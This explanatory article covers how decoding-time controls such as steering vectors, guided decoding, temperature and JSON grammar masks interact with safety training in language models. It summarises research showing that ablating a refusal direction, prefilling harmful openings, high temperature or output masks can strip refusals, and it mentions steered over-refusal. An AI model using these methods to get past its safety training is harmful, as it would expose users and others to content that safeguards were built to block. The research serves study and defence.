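# How decoding-time steering interacts with behavior learned in training

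## What are decoding-time controls, and what is a trained disposition?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most of its behaviour comes from training, in which developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Whoever runs the finished model can also change its behaviour while it writes, without changing the weights. They can forbid certain words, make others more likely, alter the signals inside the network, or generate several answers and keep one. These methods are collectively called *decoding-time control*, because "decoding" is the field's traditional word for turning a model's predictions into text.

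Many products combine decoding-time controls with trained dispositions. A company may take a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests and force its output into a fixed data format that other software can read. The refusals may persist, weaken or disappear. Telling these outcomes apart takes some knowledge of how a model generates text and what training changed in it.

### How a language model generates text

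A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text written so far, the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In a vocabulary of only three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

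The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, write the probability of a whole response as a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the response tokens. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so choosing a different token early on changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

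Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Two common settings adjust the draw. Temperature divides every logit before softmax; at a temperature of 0.5, the three tokens above move to about 87%, 12% and 2%. Top-p keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. For example, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, following the developers' recommendations where these existed. Some such setting is always in force, so an experiment with "no control" is one that uses a stated default.

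Researchers call the trained model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token or response. Decoding-time controls change the model's output but leave the policy as training made it.

### What training changes

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then drifts into fragments about governors, executive orders and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stops.

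Developers mostly use three methods for that further training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example responses and raises the probability of each next token in them. Preference training uses judgements, made by people or other models, about which of two whole responses is better. Developers usually fit a *reward model* to these judgements to score new text, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A variant, direct preference optimisation, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Developers often add a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the policy near its starting point.

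These methods change next-token probabilities in different ways. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, feeding identical text to both versions. The probabilities showed almost no change at more than 83% of token positions with one training recipe and at more than 98% with a stricter one. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions. The average shift was larger near the start of a response under every method.

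The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. When the team inserted a small fraction of the reinforcement-trained model's tokens into the base model's output, accuracy rose to the trained level. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's output lowered it to the base level. These were reasoning problems, and refusals may behave differently. Still, the swaps show that a control can cancel an effect of training by changing only a little text, if it changes the right tokens.

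A *trained disposition* is a tendency that a model learned in training. Because the model's output varies between samples and prompts, researchers measure a disposition as a rate over a set of prompts. For refusals, they usually measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it answers them (the *harmful compliance rate*), and how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (*over-refusal*). These rates depend on how responses are scored. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) scores each response twice, by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by running a classifier for harmful content. The two scores can differ because a response with no stock refusal phrase can still be harmless, for instance if it is incoherent.

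### Four points at which a control can act

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of adapting a model by what they modify: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the network's internal activations. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Prompting acts before decoding, so it is not a decoding-time control. The remaining methods fall into four families, described here in the order in which they act.

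**Activation steering** changes the network's activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token and that each layer updates. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering in three steps: choose a concept, compute a *steering vector* that captures it, and add the vector to the activations at chosen layers during generation. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A developer might use one to give a customer-service assistant a warmer tone, and can remove it at any time without retraining the model. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give when they sell a model only through an online interface.

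**Guided decoding** uses a reward model, a second language model or a value function (an estimate of how well an unfinished response will turn out) to raise the probabilities of some tokens and lower those of others. If a scorer adds 2 to the logit of the middle token in the three-token example, that token rises from 24% to about 71%, and the leading token falls from 67% to 26%. Temperature also changes the probabilities, but more bluntly. It sharpens or flattens the whole distribution without changing the order in which the model ranks the tokens. A user might raise it to get twenty varied names for a café and lower it to get consistent answers to factual questions.

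A **mask** sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest to total 100%. If it forbids the most likely of the three tokens, the other two rise to 73% and 27%. *Constrained decoding* computes a new mask at every step so that the finished output fits a grammar or schema. For example, a restaurant's booking software may need every reply as JSON, a standard data format, with fields for a name, a date and a party size. The remaining tokens are scaled up however unlikely they were. If a model gives 99% to the word that begins a refusal and the schema permits only an opening brace, the brace gets 100%.

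**Best-of-n** draws n finished responses and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. It suits maths homework software, which can generate several solutions and return the one that a checker rates best. Welleck and colleagues describe a similar method that checks the solutions with a calculator and then returns the most common answer. Neither method needs access to logits or activations. Selection can only return what the policy produces, but more draws make rare responses more likely to appear. A type of response with a 2% chance per draw has about a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 16 draws.

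### Refusals depend heavily on their opening words

Refusals follow a standard form. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how two chat models replied to 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers tested how much these openings matter by supplying the first words of the reply to the base versions of both models, which had no refusal training. GPT-4 judged the results. Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2 base model produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Some other refusal openings worked less well, leaving the Llama-2 rate as high as 16.4%. A base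 model has evidently learned from ordinary text that what was requested rarely follows this kind of apology. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the opening likely and changing little else.

Two further measurements indicate that it does so. Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence between each chat model and its base version at every position of a set of harmful answers, and found that it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They also forced the chat models' replies to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. As they lengthened this opening, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. A refusal rate close to 100% can therefore depend on the first few tokens, and a control that changes those tokens affects refusals far more than one that takes effect later.

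Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the concentration to the way models learn. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already expects the rest of it, so the later tokens of a training example carry little new information. The researchers prove a version of this for an idealised case. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the gradient of the predicted probabilities at those positions stays below a constant times √(2ε). But in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, typical probabilities level off nearer 0.5 than 1, and with ε that large the bound restricts almost nothing. The measured rise in probability after the first tokens still supports the direction of the argument.

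Other training designs spread the effect over more tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn back to a refusal. This increased the model's divergence from its unaligned version at later token positions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess a request before committing to an answer. Its aligned and unaligned versions then diverge throughout the assessment, with a peak near the token that carries the decision.

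Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, also fit the first-token account only in part. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave 1,946 prompts to four open reasoning models, generated five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five replies from each chain. The outcome varied much less once they fixed the chain, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses. On prompts they examined closely because the reasoning made the most difference, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome in a model trained on another model's outputs, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was determined more gradually.

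### One direction in activation space carries part of refusal

Refusal also leaves a compact trace inside the network. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

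From the candidates at different layers and positions they kept the vector that worked best on held-out prompts. This is the *refusal direction*. Adding it to the activations, x′ = x + r, made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. For the opposite test the researchers removed from every activation its component along the direction:

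x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now refused far fewer. Their general abilities hardly changed: on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 against 79.9 before. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation and stereotypes, did drop, by 2.3 points for the same model.

The "single direction" in the title is a stronger claim than some of the paper's own results support. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a separate set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. Something besides the direction was therefore sustaining refusals in Llama-2. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction's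 name describes what the vector does, and that the vector may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions with non-negative weights controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal in 2025. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful even when its refusal is suppressed.

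In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) help explain why a single direction had looked sufficient. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. When the safety direction was removed, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

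Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

### Reinforce, conflict and undo

A drop in refusals under some control isn't enough to show that the control interfered with training, because the same control might have lowered refusals in a model that never had the training. Finding out takes four measurements: a model without the training and one with it, each with the control off and on. The following example uses invented refusal rates on harmful requests.

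| | Control off | Control on | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Trained model | 90% | 40% | −50 points |
| Effect of training | +80 points | +35 points | −45 points |

The control lowers refusals by 5 points in the untrained model and by 50 in the trained one. The difference, −50 − (−5) = −45, is the *interaction*. Subtracting along the bottom row gives the same number, 35 − 80 = −45, because training adds 80 points without the control and 35 with it.

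A control *reinforces* training when it moves the trained model further in the direction that training moved it, and by more than it moves an untrained model. If a control took the untrained model from 10% to 15% and the trained one from 70% to 90%, the interaction would be +15. A control *conflicts* with training when it pushes the trained model back, again by more than it pushes the untrained one. It *undoes* training when it removes the whole training effect, so both models behave alike with the control on. The table shows a conflict, in which 35 of the training effect's 80 points remain.

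Suppose instead that the untrained model had fallen from 60% to 10%. The trained model's fall from 90% to 40% would look just as alarming, but training would add 30 points with or without the control, so the interaction would be zero. An experiment on trained models alone cannot distinguish this case from the one in the table. For instance, Arditi and colleagues tested only chat models.

The sign of the interaction can also be misleading, because a positive value doesn't always mean that the control and the training conflict. Qi and colleagues tested prepared openings on the Llama-2 base and chat models. Starting the reply with an apology cut harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1% in the base model, while the chat model stayed at 0%. The interaction is +66.5 points because the apology and the training both prevent harmful output, and the chat model had no room to improve.

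Floors and ceilings also distort the invented example, since a refusal rate of 10% cannot fall by 50 points. Comparing odds is a useful check, and the conflict remains on that scale. The control roughly halves the untrained model's odds of refusing, from 1:9 to 1:19, but divides the trained model's odds by 13.5, from 9:1 to 2:3. Sample size also matters. With 100 independent prompts in each cell, the interaction of −45 points has a 95% margin of error of about ±13 points, and an interaction of −10 could easily be noise.

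"Untrained" means only that a model lacks the training in question. Comparing a trained model with a base model captures the effects of everything developers did after pretraining, from answer format to safety. A base model may also ramble without refusing or complying, which makes its refusal rate hard to interpret. A cleaner comparison uses two copies of one chat model that differ in a single stage of training.

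## What happens when decoding reweights a trained model's probabilities?

Preference training and guided decoding both use scores to change how likely each response is. Their mathematics is so similar that we can predict how they should combine with a short calculation. The prediction is idealised, but it gives a baseline to compare the experimental results with.

### Rewards from training and decoding add up

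When developers train a model on preferences with a KL penalty, they look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets the cost of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, take as their starting point:

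π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The probability of each response y is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r. Z(x) rescales the results to total 1. A smaller β, which corresponds to stronger training, makes the factors more extreme.

Guided decoding can multiply the result by another factor of the same kind, exp(w × s(x, y)), where s is the score from a second reward model and w is the weight given to it. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

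π_guided(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β + w × s(x, y))

In this idealised setting, the two rewards add, so guiding a trained model gives the same policy as training the reference model on both rewards at once. Shi, Chen and colleagues use a related idea in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* to combine models trained for different goals. They mix the models' next-token predictions using weights that the user chooses when generating.

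Temperature adds no reward of its own. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so a setting above 1 weakens all the model's preferences, regardless of where they came from.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer a harmful request. The reference model refuses half the time, so its odds of refusing are 1 to 1. Training multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the refusal rate to 90%. The table shows the effect of three controls on both models. The two decoding rewards are as strong as the training reward, so one multiplies the odds of refusal by 9 and the other divides them by 9.

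| Control | Untrained model refuses | Trained model refuses | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (1:1) | 90% (9:1) | +40 points |
| Reward for refusing | 90% (9:1) | 98.8% (81:1) | +8.8 points |
| Reward for answering | 10% (1:9) | 50% (1:1) | +40 points |
| Temperature 2 | 50% (1:1) | 75% (3:1) | +25 points |

The reward for answering brings the trained model back to 50%, where the untrained model started, but it also lowers the untrained model to 10%. The interaction is therefore zero, meaning the control offsets the training effect without removing it.

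With the reward for refusing, training adds only 8.8 percentage points to the probability of refusal, because that probability is already near its ceiling. Training multiplies the odds of refusal by 9 with either reward, so a decoding reward does not interact with training on the odds scale. Only temperature conflicts with training on that scale, reducing the multiple from 9 to 3.

Actual training can have a much stronger effect than a factor of 9. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the optimum for two responses when a share p of raters prefers the first. Training multiplies the first response's reference probability by p^(1/β) and the second's by (1 − p)^(1/β). Developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer a response, the odds are 4 to 1, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth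 power, about a million to 1. The model would then give that response 99.9999% of the time, which also helps explain why preference training makes outputs less varied. Temperature 2 would still leave odds of about a thousand to 1. A model at its training optimum should therefore keep nearly all of its learned preference at moderate temperatures wherever raters clearly agreed.

### Changing the strength of training afterwards

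The formula suggests a way to adjust training without repeating it. Liu and colleagues introduced this as *decoding-time realignment*. They proved that optimal policies trained at different strengths are all mixtures of the reference and a single trained model:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^λ

The ratio in brackets isolates what training changed, and λ sets how strongly to apply that change. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 gives the model that training with half the β would have produced. In the refusal example, λ = 2 squares the training factor and gives odds of 81 to 1, while λ = ½ gives 3 to 1.

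That last result matches temperature 2 only because the reference model refused 50% of the time. If training had instead raised refusals from 10% to 50%, again multiplying the odds by 9, temperature 2 would leave the trained model at 50%, because refusing and not refusing are already equally likely. Halving the strength of training would lower refusals to 25%.

Computing the mixture over whole responses is impossible in practice, because Z(x) sums over every possible text. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models' logits at each token:

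logits = λ × (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits)

This requires running both models, which doubles the decoding time and memory. The researchers illustrated the method with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and a request for help making a fake credit card. The reference model complied. At λ = 1 the response advised against it, and at λ = 10 it still warned the user but had begun to lose coherence. The researchers also compared realigned models with models retrained at the corresponding strength and found that the two behaved very similarly. They suggest using the method to find a promising strength with little computation, then retraining only at that value.

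The match cannot be exact, because mixing next-token probabilities isn't the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose a reply can begin with token A or token B, each with probability 50% in the reference model. A leads to one acceptable reply, and B leads equally often to an excellent reply or a terrible one. Training multiplies the probabilities of the acceptable, excellent and terrible replies by 4, 8 and 0, then rescales, so the trained model gives the acceptable and excellent replies 50% each. Training at double strength would multiply by 16, 64 and 0, giving 33% and 67%. But the token-level mixture still gives 50% each at λ = 2, because both models are evenly split on the first token and there is no difference for λ to amplify.

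Later work tried the method on more models and looked for ways to reduce the computation it needs. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied λ = 2 to four models that they had already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so decoding applied the training reward a second time. Two benchmarks measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed opponent.

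| Model | AlpacaEval 2: trained | AlpacaEval 2: λ = 2 | Arena-Hard: trained | Arena-Hard: λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

Doubling the strength helped both larger models by a wide margin, so their training had left considerable room for improvement. The results for the small models are harder to interpret. The two benchmarks give conflicting results for the Llama model, and the published AlpacaEval 2 entries for the two small models at λ = 2 are identical to two decimal places, with and without length correction, which suggests a copying error. Even so, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on Arena-Hard fell.

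Zhu and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model to imitate the mixture, so that users would need only one model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 30.0% before training, 41.3% with λ = 1.5 and 29.6% with λ = 10. The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the rise and fall resembles the loss of coherence in Zephyr. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) also starts from the problem of doubled computation and discusses retraining or imitation as remedies. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends realignment to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

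Decoding can even transfer some of the effect of one model's training to another model that never had that training. *Drift* (2025) describes a technique that subtracts a small model's logits before preference training from its logits afterward, scales the difference, and adds it to a larger model's logits.

### Guiding one token at a time

Most guided decoding uses a separate scorer, which is harder than mixing two models because the reward applies to a finished response, while the decoder must choose each token before the rest exists. The exact solution weights each token's reference probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible continuations after that token. A decoder has to estimate this average, and a poor estimate can harm the output.

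Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, show how much the results of guided decoding depend on how unfinished responses are scored. They guided the base model Qwen3-1.7B at every token and had a reward model grade the finished responses. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the unguided model scored 1.81. An earlier method called ARGS, which applies a reward model for finished responses directly to unfinished text, lowered the score to −9.57. A new value model trained to score unfinished responses raised it to 5.53. On a set of harmful requests, the unguided model scored −6.47, ARGS raised the score to −3.51, and the new value model raised it to 16.25.

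The researchers then asked whether guidance is needed at every token. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

E = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. The value model reweights the leading candidates only when entropy exceeds a threshold, which worked best at around 1.0. With natural logarithms, that is about the uncertainty of an even choice among three tokens.

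Skipping the tokens the model is confident about loses little, partly because a reward rarely changes those choices. A reward that multiplies the odds by 9 turns an even choice into a 90% preference. If the reward instead favors an alternative to a token with 99% probability, the odds are still 11 to 1 for the original token, so the model usually picks it anyway. When the reward does change a confident choice, the cause may be an error in the scorer.

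Hu and colleagues tested the method on small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, using benchmarks for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Nearly every model scored highest when the method guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. Guiding more tokens brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the score. When every token was guided, increasing the weight of the guidance made the Qwen3-1.7B and 4B models much worse on AlpacaEval. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing the same number at random. Guiding only the opening tokens did poorly on helpfulness but was competitive on harmful requests, as expected given that refusal is concentrated in the first few words.

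These experiments included base models and "instruct" versions that developers had already trained for broadly the same goals. Guidance improved both, though the base models gained more. With 20% to 40% of tokens guided, Qwen3 base models matched or exceeded the instruct versions on most of the benchmarks. Training and guidance therefore seem to reinforce each other, but with diminishing returns. The diminishing returns could come from a ceiling effect, as in the refusal example, or from overlap between what the two rewards favour.

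The scores need some caution because the reward model that graded the responses and the one behind the value model, though separate, both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and may share biases. A check with GPT-4o on selected settings gave the same ranking of sparse guidance, full guidance and search methods. A high reward on harmful requests also doesn't directly measure how often the model refuses them.

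Even with a perfect scorer, steering may not produce the ideal policy if the control is too simple. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies activation steering just before the network computes the logits, with one optimised vector for each position in the response. Such vectors generally cannot reproduce the ideal policy, because the right adjustment depends on the words written so far as well as on the position. Changing an early token also changes the context for every later token, so the full effect is hard to calculate. The method limits the damage by penalising vectors according to how much they change the token probabilities. In tests on four models, it reached the highest average reward in six of seven settings.

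### What preference training leaves unused

Even ideal training leaves some better responses less likely than worse ones. Suppose the reference model makes a worse response 20 times as likely as a better one. If training multiplies the better response's odds by 9, the worse one is still about 2.2 times as likely. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the trained policy inheriting the reference model's biases, and its method removes the reference model's influence from the choice of response.

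It compares a model after DPO with the same model just before it, when it had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Every candidate token v gets the score

A(v) = log [π_DPO(v | text so far) / π_SFT(v | text so far)]

and the method picks the token with the highest score. This is decoding-time realignment with λ taken to infinity. Without limits it would produce nonsense, because a token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would beat almost everything else. The method therefore considers only tokens that the DPO model rates at least a tenth as likely as its top choice.

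Alignment-aware decoding reuses the preferences that the model learned in training, so tests of it are a good way to examine whether decoding can reinforce training. Berdoz and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on a tenth of the training data from each of six preference datasets. To grade the results, they trained a separate reward model on the full training data for four of the datasets and used existing reward models for the other two. Alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 60% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and model.

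Training on so little data could have left an unusually large amount unused. But the method also worked on OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers had used a large preference mixture. GPT-4 Turbo chose the method's outputs over greedy ones in 71.5% of comparisons for the 7B model and 75.2% for the 13B model. Human raters gave weaker support, preferring the method to greedy decoding of a 3B Llama model 58.7% of the time. The study collected 502 judgements across four comparisons. If these were evenly divided, the margin of error for that figure is about nine points.

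Alignment-aware decoding helped less when the model had been trained more thoroughly. In their main experiments, Berdoz and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they instead updated all the weights of the 3B Llama model, greedy decoding improved and the advantage of alignment-aware decoding shrank on all six datasets, by about half or more. On Argilla, for example, it fell from 3.16 reward points to 1.61. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned more of the preference signal in training.

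The results also depended on the training method. With models trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses an explicit reward model, alignment-aware decoding raised the reward on two datasets but lowered it from 7.22 to 3.02 on a third, Skywork. The researchers explain that PPO doesn't preserve the relationship between the two models' probabilities that DPO creates. Both methods reach the same optimum in the idealised formula, but actual training runs stop somewhere else, at a point that depends on the method.

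### High temperature loses some refusals

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how temperature affects refusals in seven safety-trained Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. They first recorded each model's greedy response to every prompt, then sampled ten more responses at each of three temperatures for the prompts that the model had refused. They used a vote of three classifier models to decide whether each response was a refusal.

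At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of sampled responses were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and test sets. The other 8.1% includes incoherent text and answers to harmless requests that the model had refused unnecessarily, so it is not a harmful compliance rate. Only 100 of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench are harmful, for instance, but Qwen3.5-9B had refused 128 under greedy decoding.

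Repeated sampling makes the losses more visible. At temperature 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Sampling itself accounts for some of this, since Gemma-4-E4B, the model with the highest share, was already at 16.9% at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose proportionally more, from 3.2% at temperature 1 to 15.6% at temperature 2.

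The square-root rule from the two-response example predicts the size of the effect roughly correctly in some cases. On the WildJailbreak test set, Qwen3.8-27B preserved 94.5% of its refusals at temperature 1. Taking the square root of those odds predicts 80.6% at temperature 2, compared with a measured 84.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, the rule predicts 94.9%, compared with a measured 92.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts, it predicts 84.7%, far below the measured 93.4%.

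One reason is that the rule applies to each prompt separately. If a model is certain to refuse most prompts and refuses a few others only some of the time, temperature affects only those few, and the average falls less than the rule suggests. Top-p and similar settings can also make a large difference. With its standard top-p setting, Llama-3.1-8B produced incoherent text almost every time at temperature 2, so Howard and colleagues used another truncation method for it.

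Applying temperature to each token has a different effect from applying it to whole responses, a difference that Slocum and colleagues analyse but the two-response example doesn't show. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely answers, each with a probability of 0.1%. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, a token-level temperature of 2 lowers the refusal rate to 75%. Applying the same temperature to whole responses would lower it to about 23%, because each of the 100 answers gains probability relative to the single refusal. Unlike token-level temperature, whole-response temperature preserves the order in which the model ranks complete responses. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, a token-level temperature of 1.4 was enough to produce strings of non-words.

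Refusal-gated decoding prevents most of the losses by checking for a refusal before sampling. It first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples a fresh response at the chosen temperature. The method raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. It still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models had answered, and the median response to those prompts took 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Most of the refusals it missed opened with unusual wording.

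The check works because refusal is largely determined before the model writes anything. In all seven models, a simple classifier using the activations at the prompt's last token predicted whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). High temperature can still change the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening.

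The classifiers that judged the responses may slightly overstate how many refusals survive. They agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 responses, and they labeled the other five as refusals when most of the annotators did not. The gate preserves the greedy decision whether or not it was right, so it keeps unnecessary refusals of harmless requests and adds no protection when the greedy response answers a harmful request.

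## Do output masks and grammars block trained behaviour?

Reward guidance and temperature change a token's probability but never reduce it to zero, whereas a mask sets the probability of every token it forbids to zero. If a model was trained to respond in a form that the mask forbids, it cannot give that response, however likely training made it.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding begins with a definition of valid output. This can be a grammar, which is a set of rules for building every permitted text, or a JSON schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value each can hold. Software converts the definition into a parser that can check unfinished text. Generation then repeats four steps:

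1. The parser reads the text so far and lists every token that could come next in a valid output.
2. The model computes its logits as usual.
3. The software masks every unlisted token by changing its logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero.
4. The program picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

In the restaurant's booking software, for example, the parser would allow only digits once the text reaches the party size. Generation stops when the parser allows the end-of-text token and the program picks it. An early account of the method, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), presents it as compatible with greedy decoding, sampling and any other way of picking tokens, because the parser only removes candidates.

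The parser checks nothing but form. It excludes a misplaced comma and the first word of a refusal in exactly the same way.

### A mask can remove most of a model's refusals

A hypothetical model responds to harmful requests with a prose refusal 90% of the time and with JSON the other 10%. A fifth of the JSON replies are refusals, so its total refusal rate is 90% + (10% × 20%) = 92%. A mask that permits only JSON removes the prose refusals, and the refusal rate falls to 20%.

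The model's behaviour within JSON is the same as before. The refusal rate falls because nearly all the refusals were in prose. Whether the mask has undone the training depends on what an untrained model does in JSON. If it also refuses 20% of the time, none of the training effect remains. If it never refuses in JSON, training still raises the refusal rate by 20 points.

Real chat models are vulnerable to this because they open most of their refusals with a few stock phrases, and a grammar that requires an opening brace excludes those phrases. After the brace, the model can still apologise in a free-text field, but a schema with only a name, a date and a number has no place for an apology.

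Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced a complete loss of this kind in a working product. Many models call tools, such as a search engine, by writing a special tag that other software detects. The product's developers had enabled both tool calls and a JSON schema for the final reply. The JSON grammar blocked the tokens of the tag, so the model stopped calling tools and produced well-formed replies without the information it needed. When the researchers switched off the schema and changed nothing else, the tool calls returned.

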